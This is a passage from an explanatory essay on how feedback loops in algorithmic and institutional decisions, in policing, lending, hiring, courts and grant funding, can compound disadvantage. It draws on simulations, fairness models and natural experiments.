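To test the correction, the researchers used Oakland police records and estimates of drug use that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) with a randomly chosen area (7). The estimated number of drug offences per day was 3.69 in the first and 2.36 in the second, so the first should have received 61% of the patrols. In the urn simulation it ended up with all of them, but after the correction its share settled close to 61%. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program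 that predicts where crime will occur. Its predictions varied greatly from run to run, but with the correction they fluctuated around the right ratio.

The correction requires that officers sometimes visit every area and that analysts know how likely each visit was. It also requires that officers record the same share of actual crime in every area. Suppose crime is equally common in A and B, but officers record twice as much of it in A because they stop more people there. Two-thirds of the crime in the corrected record will then be in A. Mayson raised this difficulty about arrest data, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in such cases.

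Real crime patterns also shift more than those in the urn model. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates how a system's fairness changes over time, describes how a brief rise in crime or one wrong prediction could start a similar loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Racial disparities in patrols grew in most scenarios, but not when a shift in recorded crime drew the police to different neighbourhoods. Finding out how often the loop occurs in real police forces requires records of systems in use.

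### Five kinds of feedback loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by which part of a system a decision affects. Baumann included the classification in a doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
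| Sampling | Who comes forward | People stop applying to a college that rarely admits their group | Representation |
| Individual | What people are like | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The traits on record | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Measurement |
| Machine-learning model | The data used to build or test the model | A lender gets repayment data only from people it accepted | Representation |
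| Outcome | The result the model predicts | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

The lender and the patrols are examples of the machine-learning model loop. In these models, refusals and patrols change which cases enter the data, but not how anyone behaves. The result is *representation bias*, in which the data no longer resemble the population. *Measurement bias* is a mismatch between a record and the trait it stands for, as in Ruth's false rating. *Historical bias* is close to what Hellman calls nonaccuracy-affecting injustice, where the record is accurate but unfair treatment has changed the people it describes.

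One decision can start several feedback loops. If a bank refuses Ruth a loan, it loses the chance to see whether she would repay, she may stop applying, and her finances may suffer. Correcting the bank's data would address only the first of these effects.

Feedback loops can also reduce bias. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a website initially underestimated one group's interest in a video, and new click data corrected the error. In another, the website learned about people's interest only when it recommended the video to them. Its predictions became accurate quickly for the group that was more interested in the video, and much more slowly for the other group. They improved for the second group only because random variation led the website to recommend the video to a few people in that group.

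### Accepting some doubtful cases on purpose

A decision-maker can create such exceptions deliberately. Researchers call this *exploration*, as opposed to *exploitation*, which means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender can learn the best rule if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, however small. The lender could accept doubtful applicants at random or accept every hundredth one. It then gives more weight to the outcomes of borrowers who had been unlikely to get a loan, much as the corrected patrol record gives more weight to rarely visited areas. In one version, the lender accepts everyone it expects to repay and gives the others a chance that shrinks as their predictions get worse.

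The researchers tested these exploring rules on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had assessed with COMPAS. A conventional fixed rule did slightly better at the start. The exploring rules soon overtook it, even with their early mistakes counted, and produced smaller differences in release rates between white defendants and others. The researchers had to treat the Florida data as complete, though selective labels probably affected those data too.

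The best evidence about hiring comes from Li and colleagues, who studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés and hired about 10% of those they interviewed. The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model added a bonus for applicants unlike those already in its data.

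Suppose the model gives one applicant a 20% chance with a standard error of 2 points, and another a 15% chance with a standard error of 8 points because few similar people have had interviews. The conventional model ranks the first applicant higher, but the exploring model adds a bonus of 1.96 standard errors to each prediction, giving 24% and 31%, so it ranks the second higher. The result of the interview then goes into the data, which shrinks the bonus for similar applicants.

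| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Compared with the recruiters' selections, the conventional model cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it without being given a diversity target. When the researchers hid applicants' race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the share fell to 14%, which was still higher than the recruiters' share.

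The hiring rates for the two models are estimates. Many of the people the models chose were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred their results from similar applicants who were. Those estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not show. However, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no such insight. A more serious limit is that success meant getting hired. If the company's interviewers were biased, both models learned to choose the people those interviewers favored. The training data included performance ratings for only 296 people, too few to train a model to predict job performance.

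An employer could adopt exploration out of self-interest, without accepting either Hellman's argument or Eidelson's. For the same reason, exploration helps only when the decision-maker has something to learn. Ruth's bank already has 4,000 loans to people who earn under 35,000, and 12% of them defaulted. The bank would learn almost nothing from a few more such loans, so exploration gives it little reason to lend to her. The company that rejected her because of a false rating has more to gain, since interviewing some people with low ratings could show that the ratings underestimate women.

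### Who pays for the information

In the earlier example, a group had three defaults in ten loans. If the lender earns 1,000 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 4,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 20%. If it makes 90 more loans to the group and the true rate is 10%, it can expect to earn 45,000 (81 × 1,000 − 9 × 4,000) and will have found a group it can lend to profitably for years. If the true rate is 30%, it can expect to lose 45,000 and to see 27 borrowers default. Those borrowers may lose their homes or their access to credit, so they share the losses from the loans that give the lender its information.

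In hiring, the burden of exploration falls partly on the company, whose employees spend time on interviews, and partly on other applicants. In the study by Li and colleagues, the number of interviews was fixed, and the share that went to Asian applicants fell from 57% to 43% under the exploring model. Some of them lost an interview because the company already knew a lot about people like them, and they could fairly object that this has nothing to do with how well they would do the job.

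Recent work tries to reduce these costs. The method in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* needs no random acceptances. For each refused applicant, the lender specifies a range for the chance of repayment, such as 60% to 95%, and trains its model against the worst case within that range. In lending simulations, this did nearly as well as training on everyone's repayment data, and the researchers prove a limit on how far it can go wrong. That limit is useful only if the range is narrow, and the lender needs some basis for choosing the range. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* still uses exploration, but directs it towards cases that make predictions about refused people more reliable. On partly artificial data, its method did nearly as well as one given every outcome.

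Public agencies face the same choice when they decide whom to audit or inspect. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, note that a tax agency that relies only on past cases may miss new tax shelters, while one that explores too much wastes its staff's time. They warn against copying methods from online advertising, where results arrive quickly and there is usually one clear goal. A doubtful applicant usually wants the loan or interview, whereas someone audited to improve an agency's data gets only the burden. Early release benefits the prisoner but puts possible victims at risk, and they have no say in the experiment.

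## Models in which decisions change people's prospects

Ruth's rating was false, but her manager's decision really did leave her with a low income. In some models, an early decision similarly changes facts about a person that later decision-makers see. These models help show when an early disadvantage grows and when it fades.

### Small biases at several stages

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally able women enter a career with four selection stages. At each stage, selectors pass 50% of the men but, because of bias, only 40% of the women. After four stages, 625 men (0.5⁴ = 6.25%) and 256 women (0.4⁴ = 2.56%) remain, more than twice as many men as women. In *Compounding Injustice*, a thesis about risk assessment in criminal justice, Laufer (2019) notes that sex discrimination can be nearly undetectable at any one stage of hiring or promotion and still leave executive teams with little diversity.

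The biases multiply, but this is not yet compounding in Hellman's sense, because the wrong at each stage is separate. Selectors at the third stage reject women because they are biased against women. They cannot be holding an earlier rejection against them, since every woman they see passed the first two stages. Removing the bias from the last three stages would raise the number of women who get through from 256 to 500 (0.4 × 0.5³ = 5%), even if the first stage stayed biased.

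The effects of an early decision compound only if the decision changes something that later selectors rely on. Suppose each stage instead awards a year of training, and people who miss one year can still apply for the next. Only the first selectors are biased, and they again choose 50% of the men and 40% of the women. Later selectors look only at skill. They choose 60% of the people who had the previous year's training and 20% of those who did not. In the second year they therefore choose 40% of the men (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%) and 36% of the women (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%).

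A woman whom bias kept out of the first year may now lose the second because she lacks the skills she would have learned. That adds to the first harm, and the selector's reason for rejecting her is an effect of the first injustice, so both of Hellman's elements are present. The injustice can go on compounding for particular women even as the gap between men and women shrinks, from 10 points to 4, then to 1.6 and 0.6. The gap shrinks because missing one year lowers the chance of getting the next by 40 points, so only 40% of each gap carries over.

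### Repeated risk assessments

The gap faded because selectors considered only the previous year, whereas courts usually consider a person's whole record. Laufer models what happens when officials repeatedly classify the same defendant as high or low risk. A high-risk rating can lead to detention, which can make someone lose a job or a home and add to their criminal history. Risk-assessment tools commonly use employment, housing and criminal history as inputs.

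The model uses an urn like the one for police patrols, but gives each person their own. Each urn starts with one ball for high risk and one for low risk. If each assessment adds one ball of the kind drawn, a first high-risk rating raises the chance of another from 50% to 67%. After many assessments, a person's chance of a high-risk rating settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, although everyone started with the same chance.

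The outcome depends heavily on how many balls each assessment adds. If each adds ten, the first high-risk rating raises the chance of another to 92%, and about four in five people's chances eventually settle below 10% or above 90%. If each adds only a tenth of a ball, the first rating raises the chance to 52%, and most people's chances stay between 30% and 70%.

Group averages stay where they start, as they did for patrols of two areas with equal crime. Laufer shows that if one group starts with a 60% chance of a high-risk rating and another with 50%, the gap between them stays the same. But the gap widens if every assessment is slightly biased. If both groups start at 50% and each assessment gives race a weight of 0.01, the averages are about 55% and 45% after ten assessments, and they continue to move apart. A test of any single assessment could miss a bias this small.

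To find out whether sentences affect later ones, Laufer collected records of people Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas sentenced in cases from 2011. Laufer then compared people with similar criminal histories, risk scores and current offences who received different sentences. Among 6,215 cases, each extra day in the original sentence was associated with 0.129 extra days in new sentences up to two years after the earliest release date, or about 47 days per extra year. Among 1,473 people whose only conviction was for the same drug offence, the figure was 0.094 days, or about 34 days per extra year.

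If every later day had the same effect in turn, 100 extra days would lead to about 115 in total (100 ÷ (1 − 0.129)). That increase matters, but it is much smaller than in the version of the urn in which one rating nearly settles a person's future. The estimate is also uncertain, because judges may have known things that the records did not show, such as a juvenile history, and given longer sentences to people who were already more likely to return. Even if the effect is real, some of it may come from closer supervision after release, which would lead officials to catch more offences without anyone committing more. Natural experiments in which courts assign judges at random provide a stronger test.

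Laufer also found that black defendants accumulated more new prison time than white defendants, but the difference was too small relative to the sampling error to be conclusive.

### How a false belief can become true

People may also change in anticipation of decisions, as in the self-confirming stereotypes that Eidelson describes. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model this response and show how it can confirm an employer's low opinion of a group whose members began with the same abilities as everyone else.

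In their model, workers first decide whether to train for a better job. Employers cannot see who has trained, only a worker's group and test result, and they promote workers when they expect to gain from it. The following figures fit one of the paper's examples. Promotion is worth 7,000 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly across workers from 0 to 10,000. An employer gains 2,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3,000 by promoting an untrained one. On the test, 70% of trained workers pass and 80% of untrained workers fail. Everyone else gets an unclear result.

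Employers promote those who pass and turn down those who fail. What they do about unclear results depends on how many people in the group they think have trained. If it is half, a worker with an unclear result has a 60% chance of being trained (0.5 × 30% against 0.5 × 20%), and the employer breaks even. Employers therefore promote workers with unclear results from groups in which they think more than half have trained, and refuse them otherwise. Either policy can sustain itself:

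| | Employers promote on an unclear result | Employers refuse on an unclear result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 70% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth to a worker | 5,600 (80% of 7,000) | 4,900 (70% of 7,000) |
| Workers who train | 56% | 49% |
| Workers promoted | 65% | 34% |

Each column is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Employers who promote on an unclear result find that 56% have trained, which is enough to justify the policy, while those who refuse find that 49% have, which is too few to justify promoting.

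Now suppose 56% of workers in both the majority and the minority have trained, but employers wrongly believe that only 45% of the minority have. They begin to refuse minority workers with unclear results. The next minority workers see that training is worth less to them, and only 49% train, so the employers' false belief that fewer than half have trained becomes true. An employer who checks the figures will correct the estimate from 45% to 49% and continue to refuse minority workers with unclear results.

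Employers lose as well as workers, because employers earn more from a group in which more people train. But no single employer can fix the problem, since workers train before they know whom they will work for. The refused workers include about 15 in every 100 members of the minority who trained and got an unclear result.

If the original belief came from prejudice, then on Hellman's definition an employer compounds an injustice by rejecting a worker whom that belief discouraged from training. If the belief began as an honest mistake, it is harder to find an earlier injustice to compound. Eidelson's objection is the same in both cases.

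### When a quota fails to remove the belief

Coate and Loury then consider a government requirement that employers promote both groups at the same rate. This quota could end the stereotype by giving minority workers a reason to train, but the result depends on how employers meet it.

If the majority makes up 95% of workers, employers find it cheaper to promote more of the few minority workers than to promote fewer of the majority. Promoting all minority workers with unclear results raises their promotion rate to 59%, still below 65%. To close the gap, employers also have to promote about 14% of those who fail the test.

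Promoting workers with unclear results would by itself raise the value of training from 4,900 to 5,600, but promoting some who fail gives untrained workers a better chance and brings the value back down to about 4,830. Slightly fewer minority workers then train than before, so employers have to promote more who fail, and the share who train eventually falls to 44%. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing* equilibrium. The share of minority workers promoted rises from 34% to 65%, but employers correctly believe that fewer of them are trained than before. If the government lifts the quota, employers go back to refusing to promote workers with unclear results.

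Small changes in the figures reverse the outcome. If promotion is worth 6,000 to workers and employers gain 2,500 from each trained worker they promote, 48% of majority workers and 42% of minority workers train without a quota. The quota raises the value of training for minority workers from 4,200 to about 4,300. More of them train, so employers need to promote fewer who fail the test, which makes training even more valuable. The minority's share rises towards 48%, and the government can then remove the quota without employers returning to their old policy. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect a quota to end the stereotype when the test is a poor guide to who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best conditions.

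They also suggest paying workers for advancement instead of forcing employers to promote them. In the first example, a bonus of 300 for each promoted minority worker makes training worth 5,110 (70% of 7,300), even while employers refuse to promote workers with unclear test results. About 51% of minority workers then train, which is enough for employers to change their policy. The bonus can then end, and 56% will still train. Requiring employers to treat workers with equal test results equally would also work, but a regulator would have to see everything an employer sees about each worker.

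One experiment gives some reason to doubt the pessimistic case. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) had people play the model in a laboratory. The equilibrium without a stereotype appeared easily, but the patronizing one did not, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. The researchers attribute this to the *certainty effect*, a tendency to overvalue a sure result. A laboratory game leaves out much of what shapes a decision to train, so the experiment is better evidence about the model's assumptions than about actual quotas.

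### Loans that raise or lower a credit score

A generous decision can harm the person who receives it, as in Eidelson's mortgage example, where borrowers default and lose their homes. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, work out when this happens to a whole group. They measure the effect of a lending rule by the change in the group's average credit score:

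change in average score = sum over all scores of (share of the group with that score × share of them who get a loan × expected change for a borrower with that score)

In their main example, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is *p*, the expected change is 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*), or 225*p* − 150. This is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. Ruth's predicted chance of repaying was 88%, so the loan the bank refused her would have raised her score by 48 points on average.

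Banks usually require a chance of repayment higher than 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Loans to people whose chance is between 67% and 80% would, on average, help the borrowers but lose the bank money.

Take an invented group of 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the best risks first:

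| Number who get loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the most profitable number for the bank) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 70 | +8.6 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

Suppose a rule requires the bank to accept the same share of this group as of a better-off one, a standard called *demographic parity*. If the common rate is 50%, this group gains. At 70% it does worse than if the bank had maximised profit, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 100% its average score falls, which they call active harm.

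The rate the bank chooses depends on the size of the groups. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank makes most of its money from the other group and sets the common rate to suit that group. The researchers prove that equal acceptance rates can therefore do the most damage to small minorities. A rule that equalises acceptance only among people who would repay, called *equal opportunity*, can cause the same problem. If the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, this rule can also lead the bank to lend less to that group than it would without a rule.

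Liu and colleagues applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When they assumed that a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers. When they assumed it cost ten times as much, demographic parity did not lower the average, because the bank was already so cautious that even the higher acceptance rate stayed within the safe range. Equal opportunity did not lower the average under either assumption.

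If the bank underestimates how often a group repays, it lends the group too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. The case for equal acceptance rates is therefore stronger where the records are false, like Ruth's rating. Where the records are accurate, Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly to raise the group's average score while limiting the bank's loss. In the invented group, making 50 loans is best for borrowers. If the bank earns 1,000 on each repaid loan and loses 4,000 on each default, that choice cuts its expected profit from 10,000 to 2,500.

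These results cover a single round of lending and assume that a refusal leaves people's scores unchanged on average. If refusal lowered scores by 10 points, lending would be better for anyone with a repayment chance above 62%, so more loans would be beneficial in the model. The gains and penalties are also assumed, and credit scores don't measure what borrowers do with the money. Averages can also obscure losses for some people. Baumann identifies cases in which rules meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups much worse off.

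### What changes over many rounds

In a single round of decisions, helping a disadvantaged group usually leaves the decision-maker worse off. Several papers from 2026 find that this trade-off can weaken or disappear once decisions have had time to change people. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) requires the gap between two groups' average scores to stay within a limit and measures how much the decision-maker loses as a result. In one step, meeting the limit often strictly conflicts with the decision-maker's interests, but over a longer period, simple policies that prioritize raising people's scores keep the loss low.

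Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the credit-score model and find that a lender that puts more weight on fairness can end up better off than one that puts less, while the disadvantaged group also does better. For example, a bank that earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 4,000 on a default breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If the bank refuses her, it gains nothing, and her chance of repaying is the same when she applies again. If it lends and she repays, her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 86%, and the bank can expect to earn 300 on that loan (0.86 × 1,000 − 0.14 × 4,000). If she defaults, it can refuse her next time. On average, the first loan is therefore worth 240 to the bank in the next round (0.8 × 300).

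This reverses the one-step model's conclusion, but only under certain conditions. The researchers prove the result for rules that improve the worse-off group's position without lowering either group's acceptance rate. The proof also requires that accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than refusing them would. If the rule may also reduce lending to the better-off group, the gain from one group has to outweigh the loss from the other.

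A lender's results can also improve because borrowers are worse off. If a lender judges its results by how often its predictions are wrong, either decision about a person with a 50% chance of repaying will be wrong half the time. If a default reduces that chance to 20%, refusing the person will be wrong only 20% of the time. The lender's predictions have then improved because the borrower's finances have got worse. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that better results for the lender do not prove that borrowers have benefited.

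*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reverses another of the earlier findings. In the 2003 credit data, equal opportunity looked like the safer rule because it avoided excessive lending. In the paper's simulation, people gradually stop applying if their group is often refused. A lender that follows equal opportunity meets the standard early and then behaves much like one that only maximizes profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never gets a loan, and women gradually stop applying. A lender that aims for equal average wealth serves nearly everyone and closes the wealth gap, while keeping about two thirds of the maximum profit.

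Much of this difference comes from the researchers' assumptions about default. In the simulation, a borrower who repays becomes wealthier and one who defaults loses nothing, so every extra loan either helps the group or leaves it unchanged. In the credit-score model, a default lowers the score by twice as many points as repayment raises it. With a penalty like that, lending to nearly everyone could lower the wealth of the group the policy is meant to help.

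## What natural experiments show about early setbacks

The models use an assumed effect for each decision, such as how much a default lowers a credit score. These effects are hard to measure because people who receive bad early decisions usually differ in other ways from those who don't, which weakens Laufer's Philadelphia estimates. Natural experiments avoid this problem because chance determined who had the setback.

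### How luck makes a fair comparison

Many courts assign cases to judges in rotation. Suppose two bail judges each see 1,000 defendants, and the strict one keeps 600 in jail until trial while the lenient one keeps 400. Because rotation gives both judges similar defendants, a later difference between the two groups should come from the judges. If 560 of the strict judge's defendants are convicted and 530 of the lenient judge's are, then the 200 extra detentions produced 30 extra convictions, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 15 percentage points (30 ÷ 200).

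That figure applies only to *marginal* defendants, those whose detention depended on which judge they got. Both judges would detain someone with a long record of violence and release someone with a first shoplifting charge, so the figure doesn't measure detention's effect on either. The method also assumes that the bail judge affects convictions only through detention, and that the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient one would.

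A narrow cut-off works similarly. If a funder ranks 100 applications and funds 20, the applicants in 20th and 21st place are probably about equally good. If the careers of people just above and just below such a cut-off differ greatly ten years later, the grant probably caused the difference. Comparing first place with 100th would not show the grant's effect, because those applicants probably also differ in ability.

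### Jail before trial

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) applied the judge method to more than 400,000 cases from Philadelphia and Miami and linked them to tax records. For marginal defendants, detention raised the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mostly because more of them pleaded guilty. Detention also made them about 9 percentage points less likely to have a formal job three to four years later.

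Dobbie and colleagues think detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations. Someone in jail on a minor charge may get home sooner by pleading guilty than by waiting for a trial. They also think the resulting conviction makes employers less willing to hire the defendant.

Two people may have done the same thing and faced equally strong evidence, yet only the one who drew the strict judge pleaded guilty and now has a conviction. The difference between their records comes almost entirely from the judge's early decision. An employer or risk-assessment tool that treats convictions as a proxy for conduct will still rate them differently. Checking the record for errors won't fix this, because the conviction really happened.

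Pretrial detention prevented some crime and some missed court dates before trial, but it had no detectable effect on crime overall, probably because offending increased afterwards. A bail judge who looks only at the months before trial would miss any later increase.

### Minor charges that prosecutors drop

Misdemeanours, which typically carry less than a year in jail, make up 80% of American criminal cases, or about 13 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021). In *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2023), Agan, Doleac and Harvey studied what happens when prosecutors drop non-violent misdemeanour cases. They used records from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Defendants there get a prosecutor for their first hearing almost at random, and some prosecutors drop far more cases than others.

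The sample covered 67,553 cases, and prosecutors dropped 21% of them at that hearing, according to a Colorado Department of Public Safety summary, *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (2021). For marginal defendants, dropping the case cut the likelihood of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53% and the number of new complaints by 60%.

Of the cases that went ahead, 74% ended without a conviction, so punishment may not be the main reason for the effect. Agan and colleagues found the largest effects among people with no previous record, which suggests that preventing a first record matters a great deal.

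New complaints, like arrests, depend partly on how officials behave, and officials may be quicker to act against someone who already has a record. In that case, the early decision would still affect the later one, but a different remedy would be needed.

The researchers got a second test when a new district attorney, Rachael Rollins, told staff to presume against prosecuting such offences. The share of cases that were dropped rose by 15 to 20 percentage points in her first ten months. Defendants again had less contact with the courts afterwards, and Law360 reports that the researchers found no sign of a rise in police reports of these offences. It also reports warnings against sweeping conclusions, including one from the economist Alexander Tabarrok. That caution is sensible, because a prosecutor who drops more and more cases eventually reaches defendants quite unlike the marginal ones, and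 a widely known rule may tempt people who have never been to court to offend.

### Prison in Norway

An early setback does not always lead to another. *Incarceration, Recidivism and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) studied Norway, where courts assign judges at random, and found that prison lowered marginal defendants' chance of reoffending over five years by 29 percentage points and their number of criminal charges by 11 per person. A statistical comparison of the same people that ignored the random assignment suggested that prison increased crime. These conflicting results are a good reason to distrust such comparisons elsewhere too.

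The reduction in crime came from people who had no job before prison. *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, a Cato Institute brief, explains that Norwegian prisons offered them rehabilitation, job training and help on release, and that they had stronger ties to legal work afterwards. People who already had jobs lost them, and their skills deteriorated. Prison seems to have had little effect on how much crime they committed.

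*Intergenerational Effects of Incarceration*, by the same researchers, looks at fathers. Prison had no effect on their reoffending and cut their employment by 20 percentage points, so even within one prison system, the same sentence helped some people and set others back. The researchers found no evidence that a father's imprisonment changed his children's school results or criminal behaviour.

The Norwegian and American results don't directly conflict, since jail before trial offers little training and a Norwegian sentence may offer a lot. But they do show that an early negative decision doesn't always make later ones more likely. This matters more for Eidelson than for Hellman, because Eidelson's argument depends on how a decision changes the distribution of opportunities, and a sentence that leads to steady work could narrow a gap between groups. Hellman can reply that Charles loses years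 of freedom because of his childhood abuse, whatever he learns in prison.

### Time out of work

Researchers can also assign setbacks at random, by sending employers invented applications that differ in one respect. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013) sent 12,054 résumés to 3,040 job openings in 100 American cities and randomly varied how long each applicant had been unemployed. Applicants who had been out of work longer received fewer callbacks. Most of the decline came in the first eight months, by which time callbacks were about 45% lower than after one month.

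The fall was steeper in cities where jobs were plentiful. When most people find work quickly, an employer may wonder why others passed over an applicant who has been looking for months. During a slump, the employer can infer very little from the same gap. Kroft and colleagues conclude that employers treat a long spell of unemployment as a sign of low productivity and know that it is a weaker sign when work is scarce.

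An employer who reasons this way is relying on other employers' decisions. If prejudice lengthened Ruth's search from two months to eight, the next employer would count those refusals against her and might think it was judging her ability. The experiment does not show that employers are wrong on average, because people with long gaps may be less productive. It also measures only callbacks, not what happens after someone is hired.

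### Just above and just below the line

Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied the Veni, a Dutch grant for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. They compared applicants whose review scores put them just above the funding line with those just below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money. By 2018, narrow winners from the 2000 to 2008 rounds were also 1.5 times as likely as near-winners to be professors, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018).

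Bol and his co-authors found no evidence that winners got more grants later because the money had let them do better research. Later reviewers seem to have counted the first grant itself in the applicant's favor. Near-winners also applied for other grants less often, which explains part of the gap. Bol questions whether funders should count earlier grants as merit at all, and suggests that they encourage near-winners to try again.

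*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) gives a more hopeful picture. It compares young American scientists who narrowly missed grants from the National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won them. A near miss made a scientist more than 10 percentage points more likely to disappear permanently from the agency's system. But those who stayed later wrote more influential papers than the narrow winners did.

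Part of the near-missers' advantage could come from the weakest of them leaving. Suppose there are ten scientists on each side of the line, one at each score from 1 to 10 for the quality of their later work, so each group averages 5.5. If the two weakest near-missers give up, the remaining eight average 6.5, though nobody has improved. Wang and his co-authors report that such sorting does not account for the whole advantage, so the setback seems to have spurred some people on. But this finding covers only those who stayed, and doesn't show what the people who left would have achieved.

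The Dutch and American results could both be true of the same person. A scientist might respond to a near miss by writing better papers and still lose a professorship to someone with more grants.

### Clearing the record

If a record causes the harm, removing it should undo some of it. More than a third of working-age Americans have a criminal record, and at least two-thirds of employers check for one, according to the NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?*

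In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) studied people in Michigan who had persuaded a court to hide a conviction from public view. Within a year, their wages rose more than 22% above their previous trend, mainly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found more. Very few committed further crimes. But only 6.5% of those eligible obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible.

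That low figure is a problem for the wage estimate. The few who apply may do so because they are looking for work, and some would have found it anyway. In *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) could separate the effect of a reduced conviction from the effect of looking for work. After California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned some felonies into misdemeanours, the public defender in San Joaquin County reduced thousands of convictions without waiting for people to apply. For many people the order depended on the first letter of their surname, as a Cato Institute (2024) brief explains, so the researchers could compare people whose convictions were reduced early with others still waiting.

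People who had probably requested the change themselves did better afterwards, by about as much as in earlier studies. The much larger group whose records changed without a request gained nothing. The likely petitioners earned less than the others in the year before the reduction ($6,003 against $7,920), but the Cato Institute notes that they had already started to find work by then. The researchers also told a random selection of people about their new record, in case they hadn't heard, but this made no difference.

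Reducing a felony to a misdemeanour was a mild remedy, because the record still shows up in a background check. In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Agan, Garin and colleagues studied laws that remove records altogether, and again found no improvement in employment on average. The Clean Slate Initiative points out in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* that the part of the evidence from Pennsylvania covers only cases that never led to a conviction. That part therefore provides little evidence about the benefit of hiding a conviction.

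The effect was smaller than employers' own answers would suggest. In a survey that Agan and colleagues published with the study's 2025 appendix, 68% of 806 hiring professionals said their organisation checked criminal records. Of the 382 who did such checks and knew how they worked, 72% said they were more likely to hire someone with a misdemeanour than with a felony.

People whose records disappeared did get more gig work through online platforms, which often check for a criminal record but not for past jobs. Other employers look at both, which helps to explain the overall result. Agan and colleagues conclude that a record does early damage that is hard to reverse. By the time the record is gone, the person may have five years of poor jobs and long gaps to explain, and the callback experiment indicates how employers respond to gaps. Ruth was in the same position when the auditor corrected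 her rating but the bank still saw an income of 30,000.

The misdemeanour study found that preventing a first record had large effects on crime, whereas a study elsewhere found that removing an old record had little effect on work. This supports acting early, but the comparison is suggestive at best because the places and outcomes differ.

### Measuring inherited discrimination

None of these studies establishes that the early decision was unjust. Strict and lenient judges may both stay within the law, and a funder has to set a cutoff somewhere. An applicant who narrowly misses funding is unlucky, but on Hellman's account, bad luck alone is not enough for a later committee's decision to compound an injustice. To study compounding injustice, researchers need an early decision they know was discriminatory and a way to follow its effects.

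In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) divide the *total discrimination* in a later decision into a direct part and an inherited part. The direct part is how differently the decision-maker treats people with the same record. The inherited part, which they call *systemic discrimination*, comes from discrimination in earlier decisions that made the records differ.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black school-leavers are equally able. Because of discrimination, 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants get a first job. All 200 then apply to a second employer:

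| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Have experience | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of being hired with experience | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of being hired without it | 20% | 10% |
| Number hired | 38 | 22 |

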